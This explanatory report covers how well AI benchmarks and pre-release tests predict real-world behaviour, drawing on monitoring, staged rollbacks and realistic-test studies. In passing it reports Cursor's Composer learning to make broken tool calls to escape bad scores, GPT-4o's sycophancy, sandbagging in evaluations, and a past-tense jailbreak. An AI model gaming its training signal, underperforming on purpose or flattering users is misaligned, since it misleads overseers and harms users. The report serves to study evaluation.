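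Combining several tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt acknowledges. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position across three tasks. Model A leads with positions 1, 1 and 2, against model B's 2, 2 and 1. Now add two weaker models that lose to B on every task but beat A on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay the same, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Chen and colleagues found that scoring rules have large effects in practice too. The official rankings of GSO and SWE-fficiency ordered 9 of 28 pairs of agents differently, and in SWE-fficiency an agent's ten worst tasks could account for 58.5–82.8% of the weight in its score.

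### Rare failures

A random sample of everyday use contains few dangerous cases because they are rare. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a representative sample of 1 million has a probability of $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%, of including it. Raising that to 95% requires about 30 million conversations, enough for about three expected failures. The same arithmetic applies to any representative sample, including the past conversations that OpenAI replays using unreleased models.

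Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion conversations a day, the failure in the example would happen about 100 times daily. Even a test of a million conversations with no failures would give little reassurance, because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate.

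A stress test can find rare failures by including far more of the dangerous cases than occur in use. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes customer records it should have kept, but only when someone asks it to clean up a database. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains such a request, and the agent gets 1 in 1,000 of them wrong, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million. A random sample of a million conversations would contain only about 100 clean-up requests. Testers who write 3,000 of these requests have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and 30,000 should produce about 30 failures. A field trial can't easily do this because its users choose what to ask for.

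The testers then weight the results by their shares of use:

| Conversations | Share of use | Number tested | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up requests | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 | 0.0001 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 observed, but up to 30 in 10 million |

Weighting gives the right answer of 1 in 10 million. Dividing 30 failures by all 1,030,000 tests would give about 1 in 34,000, nearly 300 times too high. With only 30 failures, chance alone leaves the weighted estimate uncertain by about 40% in either direction. The second row is a bigger problem, because even a million ordinary conversations can't rule out a failure rate that would add far more to the estimate than the first row does. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the testers' reasons for believing that ordinary conversations are safe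 and their figure for the share of clean-up requests.

Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each test query. They measure the probability that the query produces a harmful answer, which may be small but not zero, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, work out how quickly the probabilities rise as queries get rarer, and extend that trend to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is a wide margin. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries in use, so the trend may no longer apply if users start asking for something new.

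### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness provides the same minimal interface for every company's models and lets each model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory-management features. With OpenAI's models, it keeps their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

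Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, but these scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting on both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 points.

A difference that large can easily mislead people who compare models. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. News reports compared this with Astra's 99.9%, which made the improvement look like 92 points, when it was 55 on the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

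OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, keep the reasoning and summarise old material. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because they are closest to real use. The company benefits from higher scores, but it makes the same argument as the advocates of realistic testing.

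ARC Prize argues that a generic harness exposes a model's weaknesses and treats all developers alike. A harness designed around one company's features would make it hard to tell whether that company had the better model or just the better memory system. But someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT for a long task learns little from a test that removes ChatGPT's memory system. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled. It also says that the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", so even a score of 99.9% would be little guide to how often Astra would fail at an office job.

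### From a score to a forecast

Many defenders of benchmarks concede that a controlled score should not be read as a forecast without separate evidence. Hardt says that accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets, and that multi-task benchmarks for language models lack the stable rankings of the ImageNet era.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a way to gather some of this evidence before relying on a ranking. Its example is AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on industrial equipment. Evaluators would rank the agents on all but one of its six groups of tasks, such as those on chillers, then check whether the order holds for the remaining group, such as hydraulic pumps. They would also reword the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates and add irrelevant details. An agent that really solved the original problem should do equally well on these versions. The proposal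 then combines the results into a single score,

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar{Y} - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the agent's average result, $\sigma$ measures how much its rank varies across the new conditions, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to held-out results. An agent with a slightly lower average could then rank above one that does brilliantly on chillers and badly on pumps.

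An agent could pass all of these checks without ever working in a real plant. The checks would give the plant's owner more reason to trust the leaderboard's ranking, but the owner would still need results from the plant to estimate how often the agent they choose will fail there.

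## The case that pre-release tests cannot be enough

Even a very realistic test takes place before release, with users and software that the evaluator chose. Some researchers and officials conclude that safety can't depend on such tests alone. They want developers to release systems gradually, monitor them in use and keep the ability to withdraw them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out this view for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They consider pre-release tests valuable but point out that controlled settings can't account for everything that happens in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a NIST profile for generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both require monitoring after release.

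### Use changes after release

Some of the best data on how use changes concern coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) records how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. More experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step more often, from about 20% of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with around 750.

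Users' approval habits can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent attempts a damaging action in 1% of sessions. Users who review each step catch nine in ten of these attempts, and users who approve everything automatically catch none. If users approve automatically in 20% of sessions, damage occurs in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28% of all sessions. If that share rises to 40% as users gain experience, the damage rate rises to 0.46%. A trial with new users would therefore underestimate the damage that experienced users suffer.

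The real effect could be smaller, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been supervising it differently. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so use doesn't always become more autonomous.

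People also start asking for different things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company was seeing more use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" than it had a year earlier.

If only the mix of request types changes, a developer can reweight its old test results, but it needs monitoring to learn the new mix. Reweighting can't help with a new type of request, and replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, would also miss such requests until some users had made them. These limits are a good reason to monitor and to repeat tests, but they don't make the original tests useless.

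### Systems that learn or remember

The weights of most current language models, the numbers set in training, stay fixed after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning, using the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction might gradually refuse less. After six months, the safety report would no longer describe the model in use, even though nobody had attacked it. New learning could also overwrite safety training, because the same weights hold both.

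The Initiative concedes that frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, and may not for some time. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does something close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after running its tests on each one. A model can therefore learn from use and still be tested before each release, as long as the updates come in batches.

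Composer also learned some unwanted behaviour from live use. Cursor discarded training examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor caught the second behaviour through monitoring and changed the scoring.

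The Initiative distinguishes this kind of learning from memory, which doesn't change the weights. A developer can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Memory can still change how a product behaves, because the harness adds old conversations to the model's input. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made ChatGPT's flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Evaluators can include some earlier conversations in a test, as Singapore AISI recommends, but they can't reproduce every user's history.

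Developers also replace frozen models with new versions. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on the company's main set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI had repeated its tests and published the new results, but the first set was out of date after 22 days.

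For models that learn continuously, the Initiative proposes automatic retesting whenever a model drifts past a set limit from the tested version. It admits that nobody has fully developed a way to do this.

### Unplanned configurations and real stakes

Customers connect models to tools, data and other models that the developer never tested together. If customers can connect any three of 50 tools, there are 19,600 possible combinations. Some programmers also leave a coding agent running overnight in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the task is finished. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release can find certain kinds of failure but can't fully predict how a system will behave in such complex settings.

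Testing combinations of tools is easier than the number of combinations makes it look. If most failures come from conflicts between two tools, a developer with 50 tools has only 1,225 pairs to check, and each test with three tools covers three pairs. A developer can also limit which tools customers may connect.

Monitoring is also difficult, because the model's developer often can't see the whole configuration. Anthropic analysed almost a million tool calls from its customers' software, but couldn't reliably group them into sessions. It couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a person reviewed the result later. The business that built the agent would know more. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track the stability of their product, and the organisations that adopt it, which check whether it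 is safe in their clinical work. It warns that separate data systems may prevent the two groups from combining what they learn.

Some situations are too dangerous to stage in a test. Evaluators can't safely give an untrusted system the power to do serious harm, so they have to infer how it would behave when the stakes are real. Gradual release doesn't remove this problem, but it lets a developer extend a system's powers in small steps.

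### Staged release as a measurement

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and counts the failures. If the count reaches a limit chosen in advance, the developer returns those users to the old version, which is called a rollback.

Suppose the old version fails seriously in one conversation in 1,000, and the developer wants to catch a new version that fails twice as often. If failures are independent, the chances are roughly as follows:

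| Conversations with the new version | Failures that trigger a rollback | Chance of a rollback if the rate is unchanged | Chance of a rollback if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

With 20,000 conversations, the developer should expect 20 failures at the old rate and 40 at the doubled rate, so a limit of 30 separates the two fairly well. If these conversations came from 1% of users, releasing the new version to everyone for the same period would have produced about 4,000 failures in 2 million conversations at the doubled rate.

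Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests each day's new data, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is about 30%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore calls for monitoring methods with guaranteed error rates under stated assumptions. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical regulator, had a plan for surveillance after release.

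The developer also has to record how much people use the system, because forty complaints from 20,000 conversations are much more worrying than forty from 2 million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about use and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start, so developers should plan their monitoring before release.

Deciding what to count may be the hardest part of monitoring. Rao and colleagues list six areas to monitor: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and effects on society. They acknowledge that the methods are still immature. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone who uses a system report possible problems, and combining the reports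 over time. This could reveal failures that the developer never thought to count, but only if users recognise and report them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update shows both the value of monitoring and how it can fail. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

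Before release, most of OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of ChatGPT looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave the favourable results more weight than the team's concerns.

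Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later traced the problem to a combination of changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

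The quick withdrawal supports the case for monitoring, but tests before release might also have caught the fault. OpenAI's rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Even the trial with a small group of users, a form of staged release, gave a misleading result because OpenAI measured whether people liked the model and not whether it flattered them.

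Monitoring also missed a more serious problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, among other things, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and the rollback restored a March version that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. The cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused such a crisis, but they do show that serious harm can continue after a rollback if nobody is looking for it.

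### Harm before detection

One objection to monitoring is that it finds harm only after someone has suffered it. In the example of a staged release, about 40 of the 20,000 conversations ended in a serious failure, whereas a test with simulated users would have harmed nobody. Defenders of monitoring can reply that a full release would have caused another 3,960 failures over the same period. That is a good reason to use monitoring as well as tests, but not instead of them. The reply also doesn't work for failures so severe that a single case would be a disaster, because monitoring would detect the first case only after it had happened.

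A rollback also can't undo everything a system has done. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the calls, and most of the irreversible actions were probably harmless. A developer could reduce the risk by delaying the riskiest powers. During the first stage of release, for example, an agent could draft emails for a person to send. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

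Withdrawing a product can also be commercially difficult. Technology companies sometimes remove AI features within days, as Stan (2026) describes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which experts considered safer, some users complained that they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position may be slow to withdraw a model that people like, which is another reason to set the threshold before release.

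### Monitoring and realistic testing

Supporters of monitoring agree with much of the case for realistic testing. Both groups want evidence about whole products and real users, and several advocates of realistic testing also want testing to continue after deployment.

Findings from monitoring can also improve the next round of tests, as *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* recommends. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, although volunteers may not be typical users.

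The two groups differ mainly over what a good test result justifies. An advocate of realistic testing could accept it as enough for a full release. Someone who considers monitoring essential would allow only a limited release, and would want new evidence whenever the system or its use changed substantially.

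## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real use

AI systems often do worse in real conditions than in controlled tests, which is part of the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe. But their performance in real use can still be predictable. If every system scored 10 points lower in real use than on a benchmark, a buyer could make a good forecast by subtracting 10 points. Forecasts go wrong when the drop is much larger for some systems or tasks than for others and this difference can't be predicted from the benchmark scores.

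Good evidence shows that scores fall when conditions become more realistic. There is less evidence on how evenly they fall, and most of it compares a clean test with a messier one. Few researchers have compared the same systems' benchmark scores with their results in real work.

### The evidence behind the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real use. Some benchmarks don't measure the skill they claim to, for example because a model can use shortcuts to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Testers also can't anticipate every way a user might phrase a request. For example, researchers have got past some models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

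Two models with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. The errors appeared in an experiment, so a developer who tested for them could have found them before release, although Bengio and colleagues, who cite the experiment, take it to imply that some harms surface only in deployment.

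Another of their sources seems stronger because it concerns "more than 300,000 real interactions" in medicine. Models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The study comes from Hippocratic AI, a healthcare AI company. Bhimani (2025), its chief medical officer, reports that 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's AI, about 49 each, to validate its safety.

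Clinicians who judge calls can notice problems that an exam would miss, such as an ambiguous instruction. But the figure counts evaluated calls and doesn't measure what happened to patients who followed the advice, and the company was assessing its own product. Unsafe answers alone also don't show that benchmark scores were poor predictors. Researchers would need to compare benchmark scores with rates of unsafe answers across several models to see whether the models with better scores were also safer.

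### Short requests to coding agents

Coding allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give an agent the same task in different words. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests that programmers had typed to coding agents.

About 88% of the real requests stated only the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. A programmer might type, for example, "this crashes on empty input, fix it". Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse. Most of the others included details such as steps to reproduce the bug, the software versions involved or the expected behaviour.

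The researchers then selected 381 benchmark problems with complete descriptions. They had GPT-5.4 sort the contents of each description by type and rewrite it in a casual style, then removed information until the mix of types matched that of the real requests. The task and the correct solution stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times, all with the same harness.

| Model | Tasks solved, original description | Tasks solved, realistic request | Rank, original | Rank, realistic |
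|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 3 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 4 | 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 6 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 7 | 7 |

Every model solved fewer tasks on the realistic test, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The losses were fairly even, at 10% to 16% of each model's original score. Multiplying each original score by 0.864, the average share that the models kept, gives the realistic score to within two points. The original scores were too high but still informative. However, nobody could have known the right multiplier without running the realistic test.

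The ranking also changed less than the scores, as defenders of benchmarks would expect. Of the 21 pairs of models, 19 stayed in the same order. In the other two, MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The change with Qwen could matter to a buyer, because Qwen cost about two and a half times as much per task as MiMo. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between MiMo and Qwen shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the averages in their results give a shift of only 1.5. On realistic requests, the two ended half a point apart, less than the roughly one point by which each model's score varied between runs. As in MÖVE, the German public-sector benchmark, only models in the middle changed places.

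#### Which missing details matter

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models. Casual wording had no consistent effect. For bug reports, removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the software versions and the miscellaneous extras lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. Removing the description of what the program should do instead lowered them by another 8.0 points. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was statistically clear for only one of the four models.

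The length of a request matters less than its content. Bug reports that gave the problem and the desired behaviour led to results 3.8 to 6.1 points better than those that gave the problem and miscellaneous extras. Only about 5% of the real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason. This missing information probably also explains why realistic requests reduced success by 9.1 points on bugs but only 3.7 on new features, since someone who asks for a feature has usually said what the program should do.

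RealSWE may exaggerate the loss in everyday use. If a programmer reports a crash on empty input without saying what should happen instead, one agent might make the code return an empty result and another an error message. Both are sensible, but the automatic tests may accept only one. In practice, the agent could ask which the programmer wanted, or the programmer could correct it in the next message, but RealSWE allowed only a single request.

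Some of the loss could also come from models having already seen the original problems, since Bengio and colleagues warn that many models may have trained on benchmark questions. If a model had trained on a problem's original description, rewriting it would remove familiar text as well as information needed to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest coding models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

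### Code that passes its tests

RealSWE changed the requests but kept the benchmark's automatic scoring, which can also create a gap between scores and performance in real use. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared automatic scoring with a fuller assessment of agents' code. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, an agent could produce working code that still needed significant human work on its documentation, formatting and general quality before it was usable in a real project. Such code passes an automatic test, which checks only whether the program works.

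An agent with a given benchmark score can save or waste a programmer's time, depending on how much tidying its code needs. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour without AI. With an agent, the programmer spends 10 minutes writing the request and checking the result. The agent's code passes its tests half the time, giving it a benchmark score of 50%. When the code fails, the programmer does the whole task by hand. If code that passes needs 20 minutes of tidying, the average task takes 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, a saving of 17%. If it needs 45 minutes, the average rises to 62.5 minutes, which is longer than the task takes without the agent.

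METR also measured working time directly in a 2025 randomised trial. Experienced open-source programmers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex coding tasks. The trial used tools from early 2025, now several generations old, so the 19% figure is no guide to current tools. The programmers' mistaken belief is more likely to remain relevant. A company that asks its staff whether an AI tool saves time may get the wrong answer, even from experts.

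Bengio and colleagues cite other studies that found gains. In some, programmers with AI assistants completed certain tasks 20–30% faster on average, and large studies found measurable improvements in customer service, consulting and professional writing. They attribute the mixed results to differences between tasks and in users' skill at working with AI. A model's benchmark score reflects neither, so a tool with the same score can be useful in one workplace and harmful in another.

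### Medical knowledge and medical advice

Early medical evaluations of LLMs focused on medical knowledge. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarises a review by Bedi and colleagues of studies published between 2022 and 2024. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. Almost 45% assessed medical knowledge, for example with questions from licensing exams, and another 19.5% assessed diagnosis.

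Language models now achieve nearly perfect scores on exams of medical knowledge. A randomised trial with 1,298 participants tested whether this knowledge helps members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models identified it in at most about a third of cases, no better than the control group.

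Most of this difference arose in the conversations between users and models, not from gaps in the models' medical knowledge. A researcher who tests a model directly gives it the whole scenario, but a person asking for advice has to decide which symptoms to mention, recognise the important part of the reply and act on it. Raising the models' accuracy from 95% to 100% would therefore have done little for these users. *ChatBench*, a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, likewise found that a model's accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how well people do with its help.

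The trial's participants did not have the conditions in the scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or ask more questions. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The results may not apply to doctors, who know which details matter and are more likely to notice a bad suggestion. Some AI systems have diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulated settings, though Bengio and colleagues consider them too unreliable and inconsistent for clinical use.

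A company testing a medical AI assistant therefore needs to decide who will use it before choosing the test. A licensing exam may be a reasonable first check on a tool for doctors, but the trial suggests that it is a very poor guide to how well a tool will work for the public.

### Robots and military sensors

Robots also have to follow instructions that people shorten. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,303 pairs of household instructions for a simulated robot, each with a detailed version and a shorter one. For example, "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". Three reviewers had to agree independently that both versions described the same task and that the shorter one was still clear. Of the six agents tested, four were models and two, ProgPrompt and ReAct, were ways of organising a model's planning.

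| Agent | Success, detailed instruction | Success, short instruction | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 35% |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8% | 35.2% | 14% |
| InternVL-3 | 38.5% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 16% |
| ReAct | 31.0% | 25.9% | 16% |

These losses varied more between models than those in RealSWE. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from second place to fifth, while the other five models stayed in the same order. A buyer who reduced every score by the average loss of about 20% would expect Qwen2.5 to succeed on 35% of the short instructions, nearly seven percentage points above its actual rate.

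Leaving out an object's location cut success from 61.9% to 47.7%. Replacing exact quantities with vague ones caused a larger drop, from 40% to 16%. The loss from omitting locations was perhaps milder because the robot could look for the object. The drop with vague quantities may partly reflect missing information, despite the reviewers' approval. Even a person told to fetch "the cups" could misjudge how many the owner wants.

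Qu and colleagues also tried one task on a physical robot arm controlled by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The detailed instruction was to take two earphones from a red and a blue cube and put them on the table, while the short version was only to put the earphones on the table. The arm succeeded in five of ten attempts with the detailed instruction and one of ten with the short one. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. The problem seems to occur outside the simulator too, but the experiment can't establish whether it is worse on a physical robot, because the researchers didn't run the same task in both settings.

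*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* includes Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

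The 90% in the title was the program's own confidence that it was right, not an earlier test score. A commander who trusted that figure would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but would get about 75. Low accuracy is less dangerous when a system also reports low confidence, because people know to check its answers, but this program reported high confidence.

Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but the Air Force can't easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images. The case is only one official's brief account, which omits the number of images tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell which change hurt performance.

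### Which differences between test and use do the damage

Most of the measured losses come from conditions that the tests left out. The robots' original instructions were all detailed, the Air Force program had been given data from only one angle, and the medical exams involved no patients. The losses range from a few points to nearly the whole score, so a buyer can't correct all benchmark scores by the same amount.

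Wrong proportions cause a milder problem, which we can estimate using RealSWE. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 53.9% of tasks with complete descriptions and 45.9% of those with sparse ones. It would score 53.3% on a benchmark with 7% sparse requests, but would solve only 46.9% of tasks in real use if 88% of real requests are sparse and the rest are complete. A tester could correct this without writing new tasks by scoring the sparse problems separately and reweighting the results to match real use. But 7% of the benchmark's 1,229 problems is only about 86, so the estimate for sparse requests could be off by some 10 points in either direction by chance.

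A score that measures the wrong outcome is harder to correct. To convert a test pass rate into hours saved, someone has to measure how long people spent fixing the code. Similarly, if developers scored a medical assistant on its answers, someone still has to measure what patients decide to do, which is the outcome that matters.

None of these comparisons measured how a model's awareness of being tested affects its capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have underperformed in experimental evaluations compared with other contexts, which researchers call "sandbagging". Sandbagging would make a model more capable in use than in the test, the opposite of the losses above. It matters most when evaluators want to establish that a model can't do something dangerous. Whether models also behave better when they recognise a test is a separate question that affects attempts to forecast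 misbehaviour.

### Which gaps shrink with newer models

Better models should close gaps that come from a missing skill. Human testers passed every checkpoint on StressWeb's disturbed websites, so the tasks were possible and future agents have room to improve. Better models should also close gaps between languages. Liu and colleagues cite figures on tool calls in which all five models made more errors in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo than in English. Qwen3-Next-80B went from second best in English to worst in Igbo.

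Every model nevertheless made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although much less Igbo text exists online, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation. A developer could train models to fill in a tool's fields in English, or have the harness translate the values. Models' knowledge may take longer to improve. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

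A higher score doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in RealSWE, lost twice as many points as MiniMax M3, the worst. In VagueBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored eight points higher than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-72B, on detailed instructions but slightly lower on short ones. Upgrading for the higher score would have made the robot slightly worse for people who give short instructions. These comparisons don't include the best current models, so they can't show that the gap persists in them.

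Some of the loss comes from information missing from the request. A stronger agent may be able to work out the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, but sometimes only the user knows it. Kim and colleagues suggest having agents ask targeted questions before they start. Changing the instructions in the harness may also help. Qu and colleagues reported that robustness more than tripled when they told their agents to focus on the target object and its final state, and not to assume details the user hadn't given.

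Better models don't fix a test that measures the wrong outcome or includes too few cases of a common condition. They can even make a benchmark less informative because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it no longer separates models once most score close to 100%, however much they differ in use. Users may also check a fluent, usually correct system less carefully, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

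### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would measure several current models, including the strongest, both on a benchmark and in real work. In coding, for example, software projects could randomly assign incoming requests to one of the models or to a programmer working without AI. Users would write requests as they normally do. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, would decide whether to accept each result without knowing who or what had produced it. Researchers would record all the human time spent and any faults that appeared over the following months.

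The researchers would also rewrite the same requests as complete benchmark problems and run each version with and without follow-up messages, giving four combinations. Automatic tests and maintainers can both score the same code, so comparing the two kinds of scoring would require no further runs. The results would show how much of the gap came from sparse requests, how much of that loss follow-up messages could recover, and how often code that passed its tests was unusable.

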